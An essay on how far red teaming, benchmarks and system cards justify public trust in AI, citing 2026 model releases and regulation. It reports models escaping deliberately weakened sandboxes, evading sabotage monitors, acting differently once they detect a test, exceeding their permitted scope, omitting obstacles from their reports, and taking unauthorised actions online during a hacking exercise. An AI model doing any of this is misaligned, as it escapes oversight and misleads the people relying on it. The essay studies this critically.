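# Red teaming and benchmarks as grounds for public confidence in AI systems

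## What red teaming, benchmarks and public confidence are

Benchmarks and red teaming are the two main ways AI companies test a model before they offer it to users. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a scoring rule, so testers can compare a model's score with other models' scores. Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or software, for inputs or situations that make a system fail or cause harm. Companies report the results of this pre-release testing in a system card, a document they publish with the model that describes its tests, safeguards and known risks. Outside testers (government institutes, companies and research groups that did not build the model) also run their own benchmarks and red-team exercises.

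Companies and governments offer the results of red teaming and benchmarks as grounds for public confidence, meaning the willingness of people outside the company to rely on a system or accept its release. How far the results justify that confidence depends on what each method produces, and the two methods produce quite different things.

### Rates and examples

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe a benchmark as a combination of a dataset and a metric that a research community takes to represent some task and adopts for comparing methods. The metric determines whether each output counts as a success and summarizes the results in one number. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), the test questions also have to be separate from the model's training data, because otherwise a high score may reflect only memorization.

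Terminology varies somewhat. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses "test item" for a single question and "trial" for one attempt at it. Evaluators often run several trials per item and often use another language model as the grader.

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot that answers customers' questions about non-prescription medicines. Its engineers write 500 questions, and a pharmacist writes a scoring rule under which an answer is harmful if a customer who followed it would exceed the dose on the label or combine medicines dangerously. Six of the chatbot's 500 answers are harmful. Its harm rate, the share of answers to this kind of question that are harmful under this rule, is 6/500, or 1.2%. If next month's version gives harmful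 answers to only three of the same questions, the engineers can say that it did better on this list.

A red-team exercise starts with a threat, defined by what harm could be done, to whom and by what route. A tester then looks for ways to make the system fail and records each failure as a finding. Testers differ in skill and in access, which can range from the public chat window to the model's inner workings. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticises AI red teams for giving too little attention to the threat, for example by attacking only the model when an easier route leads to the same result.

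For the pharmacy, the threat might be an accidental overdose. The tester is a nurse who uses the same chat window as any customer. She asks how many paracetamol tablets an adult may take in a day, and the chatbot answers correctly. She adds that she is also taking a cold remedy, and it warns her that the remedy contains paracetamol too. So she starts again, calls the remedy by a shop-brand name that the chatbot may not recognise, and asks whether she can have two more tablets because her head still hurts. The chatbot says she can. Her finding is a single transcript that ends with the chatbot advising her to take too much. Unlike questions on a fixed list, hers depended on the chatbot's earlier answers.

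The 500 questions give an estimate of how often the chatbot fails, about 12 harmful answers per 1,000 on inputs like these. The nurse's conversation shows that the chatbot fails on at least one input, which is enough to refute the claim that it never recommends an overdose. But she picked her questions because she expected trouble, so nobody can work out from them how often ordinary customers will get a harmful answer.

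Red teams do publish an attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour under a stated scoring rule. If the nurse succeeds in 9 of 40 attempts, the rate is 22.5%, but a colleague with more patience or a better trick might reach 60% on the same chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that can significantly change the outcome. The rate therefore depends on the attackers as well as the system, and so does a clean result, in which nobody observes a harmful output. The report warns that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low, because red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have little access or money.

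It would be natural to think of red teaming as simply the stricter method. A small pilot suggests otherwise. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, tested chatbots with a few fixed prompts, with red teamers, and with people who used them in realistic ways (NIST calls this last kind field testing). Annotators rated the conversations, and NIST turned their ratings into risk scores with a maximum of 10. Its example results for three chatbots were these:

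| Chatbot's task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Realistic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning journeys | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| Discussing television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Planning meals | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

Higher scores mean more risk, and scores can be compared only within a row because each chatbot had a different task. The fixed prompts produced much lower risk scores than red teaming for the journey planner, but much higher ones for the meal planner, whose eight prompts included a nut allergy and coeliac disease. These figures are only an illustration, because each task had just three to eight prompts and the rating questions differed somewhat between kinds of test. They do suggest that how strict a fixed test is depends on the inputs chosen for it.

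### Where the two practices came from

Red teaming began as a military exercise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified computer systems so that it could fix the weaknesses they found.

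A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined red teaming as an organised search for an AI system's weak points, usually by dedicated teams using an attacker's methods. AI companies took the term from computer security. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

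The meaning of red teaming shifted as the term spread to AI. A cybersecurity red team imitates a real attack on a building or a network, while people who red-team a chatbot mostly write prompts. Some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Majumdar and colleagues object that the original exercise questioned a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly probe a model they have already built.

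Benchmarks have a more commercial past, since computer buyers in the 1960s and 1970s ran the same programs on several machines to decide which one to purchase. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the idea in machine learning back at least to Bill Highleyman, who wrote his 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters and mailed his dataset to other researchers. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, backed what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined public training data, competitors working on the same task, and a referee who scored their entries. Raji and colleagues describe it as a response to a field that had been impressed by theory but not by performance. Shared test sets then spread through the discipline. A later one, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became a standard test of computer vision.

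Benchmarks developed as a way to rank machines and methods, and red teaming as a way to find faults while the owner could still fix them. People later began using both to reassure the public.

### Manual, crowd and automated red teaming

In manual red teaming, a company gives a small group of people access to its system. They are often specialists in a field such as biology or computer security, who can judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. The group's small size is the weak point, because red teamers want to cover a system's whole "harm surface", as *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls it, but a few dozen experts share many of the same habits and blind spots.

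Crowd red teaming brings in members of the public to widen the search. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, attacked eight language models. Friedler, Singh and colleagues report in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that the organisers set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, and that judges accepted about half the submissions. Because the organisers had fixed the challenges beforehand, the exercise left no room for unforeseen dangers, and some participants doubted that it was red teaming.

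Automated red teaming replaces the human tester with software. It typically needs three components, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026): an attack model that writes the inputs, a target model that answers them, and a judge model that decides whether each answer counts as a failure. The method can try far more inputs than a person could, but the judge model is a new source of error. If it fails to flag harmful answers, the measured attack success rate falls and the target looks safer than it is.

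Speed does not settle the comparison with human testers either. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) objects that such comparisons take a benchmark's threat model (the harms, attack types and contexts it covers) as given, while the harms that go undetected are concentrated in languages other than English and in non-Western settings. A faster test with the same threat model would still miss those harms.

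Red teaming and benchmarks can also overlap. When a company saves the successful attacks from last year's red teaming and runs them unchanged on every new model, those attacks become a benchmark.

### Audit and certification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI company as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both rely on deep, secure access to non-public information. An auditor of the pharmacy's chatbot would examine more than its answers, asking who chose the 500 questions, whether the engineers discarded an earlier and worse result, and what the company did about the nurse's finding. Other writers use the word more loosely, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a company's formal review of itself as an audit.

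Certification adds a decision about whether a product meets a set of requirements. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) explains that, under the international standard ISO/IEC 17065, a certification scheme consists of requirements and a procedure for checking a product against them. A product that passes may carry a seal to show users that it has met a standard. A benchmark score has no pass mark of its own, and a red team stops when its time runs out. Friedler and colleagues write that red teaming does not work as a "seal of approval", since it can assess a system only on the tests that somebody ran.

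### Confidence and trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy if it deserves confidence, whatever people believe about it. Research on trust in machines treats trust as a property of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) gives competence and reliability as examples of trustworthiness. Confidence is calibrated when it rises and falls with trustworthiness. The idea comes from studies of industrial automation, where designers had to help operators decide when to rely on their tools.

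*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A customer who trusts every chatbot will be right about the good ones, but only by luck. The test is whether she would have trusted the pharmacy's chatbot less if it had been worse. Experimenters run a similar test when they vary how trustworthy a system is and measure how much people rely on it. Test results can warrant public trust only if a worse system is likely to produce worse results and the public is likely to hear of them. Statisticians express the first of these conditions as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable.

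Greater public trust in an AI system does good only if people benefit on average from relying on it. If *n* people rely on a chatbot and each gains *b* on average, after subtracting the harms, the total effect is *n* × *b*. Persuading more people to rely on it raises *n* without changing *b*, which helps if *b* is positive and does damage if *b* is negative. Official documents often leave out this condition and treat more trust as simply good. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science introduces its guide as a way "to build trust and support confident adoption", and NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) opens with a similar statement.

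The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, reached the same conclusion about public institutions. She held that trust is valuable to people only if they place it well, and that forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having. Her examples of misplaced trust and mistrust were the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents who mistrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and left their children unprotected against measles.

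She also explained that public debate focuses on trust and neglects trustworthiness because trust is much easier to measure. A 2007 British poll found that 90% of respondents trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Such figures measure attitudes but don't show which doctors or journalists are honest, and those who are dishonest have every reason to hide it.

Confidence is worth raising where it is too low. People who avoid a trustworthy system lose its benefits, and in medicine that can itself cause harm, as *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) points out. But this reasoning applies only to systems that deserve confidence, so someone still has to find out which ones do.

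### Capable, safe and beneficial

Announcements of new models tend not to distinguish between three claims that need different evidence. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, is capable if it can answer hard questions about medicines. It is safe if it rarely causes harm, including when customers are confused or hostile. It benefits the public if, after accounting for its harms, people are better off than they would have been without it.

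A capability can make an AI system safer or more dangerous. Knowledge of toxic doses lets a chatbot warn customers but could also help a poisoner. A high score on a benchmark of dangerous biological knowledge suggests greater risk. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore separates capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way.

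A system can also be safe without being useful. A chatbot that refused every question would have a harm rate of zero under most scoring rules. NIST guarded against this in its pilot by counting a violation when a chatbot withheld permitted information, as well as when it released prohibited information.

To show that an AI model benefits people, researchers need to compare how they complete a task with and without it. CSET's explainer on safety evaluations calls such comparisons uplift studies. Researchers often use them to test whether a model would help a criminal, but the same design can show whether it helps a patient. The pharmacy would need to test whether customers take their medicines more safely with the model than with the leaflet in the box or advice from the pharmacist, which the 500 questions and the nurse's conversation don't measure.

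### From a test result to what people believe

To get from a test to justified public confidence, one has to pass through several claims, and each step can fail by itself.

The pharmacy first has to draw a conclusion about the model from a test result. It knows how its chatbot did on 500 questions and wants to know how it would do on all questions of that kind. The two results will differ by chance alone, and NIST's report AI 800-3 demonstrates statistical methods for estimating this uncertainty, using data from 22 leading models. If the questions are a poor sample, the difference is larger than the statistics show. The test must also measure the property it is named after, a requirement known as construct validity.

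A claim about a model does not automatically apply to the system in use, where the model runs with the company's instructions and filters, and customers make spelling mistakes, half-remember brand names and write in other languages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what they do reliably in real tasks. It also describes evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Some leading systems have behaved differently after recognising a test, which makes test results weaker evidence of behaviour in ordinary use.

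The step from the system in use to public benefit requires comparing how people fare with the system and without it. Uncertainty accumulates with each step. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three steps has a 90% chance of holding if the one before it held. The chance that all three hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. At 70% per step, it is about 34%.

People's beliefs have causes and may not follow the evidence. People read a headline, notice a seal or listen to a friend, and then use the chatbot or avoid it. A company can win confidence for a chatbot that harms its customers, and people may not use a sound one, just as some families did not use the vaccine.

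## What companies test and publish before a release

Most of what the public knows about pre-release testing comes from the companies' own documents. Two releases from November 2026 show the usual sequence. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, announcing one model in two forms: Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards and goes to vetted organisations. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, covering GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both companies measured how much their models could help someone cause a catastrophe, tried to break the models' safeguards, and studied how the models behaved when working on their own.

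### Capability tests and danger thresholds

Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training. One is a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, described in the company's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Testers need this version because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them.

Anthropic compares the results with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons.

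Part of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from experts who used it in two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was. The company concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

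These figures are opinions about how people would have done without the model. A control group working without it would have given stronger evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but complains that nobody outside the company can tell how high the number would have had to be to change it. He also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

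A company can judge a test inconclusive even when the score falls in the dangerous range. When Anthropic tested the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on running political influence campaigns, the model scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and because its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but they would apply to any score, so it is hard to see what this test could have established.

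OpenAI's equivalent rules, the Preparedness Framework, grade dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) explains that a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.2 Astra is at that level too. It is also High for biological and chemical capabilities, and it is the first model OpenAI has released that is High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. In one of the self-improvement tests, the model has to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy. In another, it has to work out what went wrong in failed OpenAI experiments from their code and logs.

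OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway, with stronger safeguards, so crossing a danger threshold does not necessarily prevent a release. The companies present these tests as proof that they know how dangerous a model could be and have chosen safeguards to match. The model's safety then depends almost entirely on whether those safeguards work.

It also depends on whether the company interprets its own thresholds fairly, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did not in one case. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's research progress. In the 5.2 card, it judged that its own use of the model had a smaller effect than that. Mowshowitz points to an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The figure was 2 or more in 32 of 100 refits of the data. He adds that METR, an outside tester, had just estimated roughly 1.9, although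 for a later internal model.

One day after the release, Anthropic stated in an investor filing that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true of the same model. But the policy applies when the company observes *or expects* the acceleration, and anyone who read only the card would have thought the threshold was still some way off.

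### Attacks on the safeguards

Fable relies on classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests about biology and computer security. When a classifier blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Red teamers look for jailbreaks, prompts or techniques that get past such protections.

Before releasing Fable 5, the first model in this line, in June 2026, Anthropic combined red teaming by its own staff with a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that in more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic offered this as evidence that the safeguards were robust enough for a general release. The result is narrow because it doesn't show how many jailbreaks the testers found that worked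 on only some requests, and the number of hours doesn't indicate how skilled the testers were.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer safeguard blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it describes the safeguards as equally robust. The drop could reflect classifiers that let more harmless questions through or ones that miss more dangerous questions, so the claim of equal robustness needs separate evidence from attempted attacks.

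OpenAI's September card shows how a company can design such attacks. OpenAI ran two kinds of jailbreak test on GPT-6 Astra without the extra safeguards that protect the product in use. The first used a fixed list of hostile prompts that other AI models had written to break earlier GPT models, and measured how often the model refused to help. Such a list favours the newest model, and OpenAI acknowledges that it expected the older ones to do worse. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had played no part in training, to check that the new model had not merely learned to resist familiar tricks.

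In the second test, the attackers could read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. With a budget of *n* attempts, OpenAI counted the model as passing only if all *n* failed. This is much stricter than an average. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a model will withstand 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors here too, which is stronger evidence than the fixed list provides because a determined criminal would also try more than once.

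OpenAI separately tested prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, which means successful attacks fell from about 38 per 1,000 to about 2.

Improvements do not always carry over to the next model. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse. In his review of the GPT-6.2 card, Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting this plainly and notes that the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

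### Behaviour in a weakened sandbox

A model can also do harm that no user asked for. In 2026, models from both companies got into outside computer systems while being tested by their developers. That September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

One of the main tests of the 5.2 models bears directly on this. Anthropic put them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that is meant to confine a program, and deliberately weakened it. There were more than 1,800 scenarios, and in most of them the model could complete its task only by escaping. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files that lay outside the sandbox, and Help Net Security lists the results:

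| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from 39% to 3.1% in five months is large, and the comparison between models is the most useful part of the test. The 3.1% rate, which is still about 56 scenarios, is hard to apply to ordinary use, where a model can usually finish its work without breaking any rules. Anthropic offers the result as evidence that its newer models stay within their limits. But it also reports that the 5.2 models said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

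To get closer to real use, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind its own staff give to models. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The weak point in this design is the monitor that raises the flags. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to carry out sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors, and GPT-6.2 Astra is better still at avoiding some of them. A low count of flags is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with a monitor that nothing could evade, though OpenAI had to tell GPT-6 Astra to hide, so the sabotage test doesn't show that it hid anything in the 54,000 tasks.

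### The decision, and a release that OpenAI cancelled

Companies have no formula for turning these results into a release decision. Anthropic ran most of the tests on the 5.1 models itself, and it describes the findings of outside testers as one contribution to its launch decision. A company can also release a weaker configuration to the public and keep the stronger one for vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, or it can release a model in stages. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, the news agency AFP reported that some cybersecurity customers would get the model on 3 September, other paying users would get it later, and users of the free version would not get it.

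On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had to be willing to hold back when its confidence in safety was too low. Within four weeks, at the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version that was better than earlier models in some respects. The Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên carried AFP's account of the reasons in *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn* ("OpenAI cancels AI model release over safety concerns"). Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had not met the standard for staying within its permitted scope and authority, or for how it reported its work to users.

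This is some of the best evidence that pre-release testing affects what companies release. Once a company has scrapped a finished product because of its test results, outsiders can infer at least something about how a model's tests went from the fact that it was released. They could infer nothing if the company released every model it tested. This example carries less weight because OpenAI was under scrutiny that gave it unusually strong reasons to be careful. It had recently paused some development because models it was testing had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the state of Alabama was investigating.

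Seven weeks later, OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. That sounds much like the second of Jain's two complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra. Without a published pass mark, readers of the card cannot tell whether the fault was much milder this time or the model was so much better at respecting its limits that OpenAI could accept the fault.

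### The system card and the launch announcement

Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks first, then computer security, harmful requests, the behaviour of AI agents and alignment, with capability benchmarks starting on page 166. The card reports some unflattering findings, including that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that it was less honest under pressure.

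The announcements are in nearly the opposite order. Anthropic opened its post on the 5.2 models with engineering feats, two solved problems in black hole physics, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. The introduction includes a paragraph on safety, but the safety section is sixth of eight. OpenAI opened *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* with the quality of the model's slides and spreadsheets, followed by benchmark scores and prices. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost.

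Advertising what a product can do is not dishonest, and companies do point readers to the fuller document. Anthropic summarised its alignment tests in a few sentences of its June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and referred readers to the card for the rest. Still, a customer who reads only the announcement learns mostly that the model is capable, which does not establish that it is safe.

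Cards can also change after people have read them. Six days after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also clarified which alignment tests its staff had built after training, and so could not have used to train the model, and removed a chart that had caused confusion. Two weeks later it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI lists these changes in a public log, which is good practice, but the press and most customers form their opinion in the first few days.

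A company's record is also hard to follow from one card to the next. OpenAI advises against comparing most scores with those in older cards, because it keeps changing the questions, the graders and the policies behind them. Anthropic presents its case on alignment risk as a list of changes since its last full risk report. Mowshowitz likes the format but fears that it will let Anthropic rely on old arguments for too long, since each new model weakens them only slightly. In the 5.2 card, greater capabilities counted against three of Anthropic's eight main claims. The company judged that the change was too small to overturn the first, and that it had more than enough other support for its conclusions on the other two.

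### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues applied the phrase to AI in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024). They collected publicly known cases of red teaming in the AI industry, surveyed the research literature, and compared who had tested what, how they had tested it, and what came of it.

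Feffer and colleagues found little consistency in how companies red-team their AI systems. Companies often stated the purpose of an exercise so vaguely that readers could not tell which risks the testers had looked for. Some exercises tested a bare model, and others tested a finished product. Companies also had no common standard for what to disclose afterwards or what to do about the faults that testers found. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, though they conceded that companies may be using it effectively in private.

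That concession matters because the review could only cover what had been made public, and the quality of a report doesn't establish the quality of the testing behind it. The concession leaves room for cases like the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, in which private tests had a real consequence. The cards of 2026 are also far more specific about purpose than the exercises in the review. A reader can find out what a jailbreak test covers, who wrote the attacks and which protections were switched off. Reporting is still uneven on how test results lead to decisions.

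A December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues found the same gap in the companies' written policies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the documents in which twelve companies promise how they will handle catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

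Almost none of the frameworks quantified the risk the company would accept or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. The companies also had no systematic way to look for risks nobody had thought of yet. The study graded what companies promised rather than what they did, so a company could test well and still score badly. Its criteria also come from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers can estimate probabilities from long accident records. AI developers have much less data. But a company that has never written down how much risk is too much can call almost any result acceptable, the same problem Mowshowitz found with Anthropic's biology tests.

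### What the law requires

Publishing test results used to be voluntary. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, to carry out and document adversarial testing (which includes red teaming), and to reduce any serious risks they find. Companies may sign an accompanying code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign must send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office before release. They have to publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk, so the regulator may know a good deal that the public doesn't.

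California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, puts more weight on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside involvement. The law does not require any particular test. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic has a single compliance framework for both sets of rules.

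Ordinary consumer-protection law covers companies' public claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, and it expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. A safety claim based on a measured result can be checked in the same way. It is much harder to show that a company misled customers by calling its model "responsible", so companies face more legal risk when they make more informative claims.

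In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law, but a subpoena can require companies to hand over internal test results that no company would publish in a system card.

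### Tests that nobody reports

Even an accurate card covers only the tests that the company chose to include. Sometimes the omission is visible, as when OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not Pro. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also announced that it had retired two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. That is reasonable, but it means that nobody would notice if a later model got worse on those tests.

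In other cases the tested model differs from the released one. METR examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, so the test was probably more cautious. A change in safeguards could have the opposite effect, because a late change to a classifier might open a gap that earlier red teaming could not have found.

Readers of a card can't see the omissions that matter most. A company may never have tested its model in Swahili, or on people in a mental-health crisis who write in slang. It may also have run a test, disliked the result, changed the set-up and published only the second attempt. A card with 60 good results looks the same whether the company ran 60 tests or 90, but the results are much weaker evidence if it ran 90. Medicine partly addresses this problem by requiring researchers to register many drug trials before they begin,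 so others can see when a result is missing. Neither the EU's rules nor California's require AI companies to register their pre-release tests in advance.

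## Testing by governments, independent groups and the public

An outside tester can run tests the company left out of its system card and report results the company would rather not publish. How useful this is depends on the terms of the work. Suppose the pharmacy hires the nurse from the earlier example. If its engineers choose her questions, she may never ask about the shop-brand cold remedy. If they pay her, she has a reason to keep them happy. She will learn less from an hour at the public chat window than from a month with the filters switched off. If the engineers must approve her write-up, customers may never hear of a bad result. Even if she finds a fatal fault, she can only warn people unless she has some power over the launch.

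So it matters who chooses the tests, who pays, what access the tester gets, who may publish and who can stop a release.

### The terms on which outsiders test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, does well on most of these points. British taxpayers fund it, and it designs its own tests. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI let AISI test the model with its cybersecurity classifiers switched off and read its full chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces as it works. AISI later published its findings in its own report. But it can hardly veto a release, because it depends on the companies' cooperation. In 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations".

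Its results can also help people who will never read a system card. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a test that the institute published on 1 December, two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had built a simulated company network without deliberately building in a route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. The institute listed many caveats, including that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a wrongly configured router made the start easier than intended. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

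Deep access also carries risks. In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

METR, an American non-profit, has no power to stop a release. It runs on donations and does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it examined internal company data that outsiders could not get by using a chatbot. METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much the company's research had sped up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers cannot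 check much of the argument. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to approve the text.

Much less is known about the US government's voluntary review. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that Astra had gone through the White House process and that officials had not asked for changes to its safety measures. This is the company's own account, and it leaves open who chose the tests, what access officials had and whether they tested the model themselves. The lack of requested changes doesn't show whether officials spent a month attacking the model or only held one meeting. Because the process is voluntary, a company could presumably have ignored a request. The US and British governments' AI safety institutes were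 more open in late 2024, when they published joint evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

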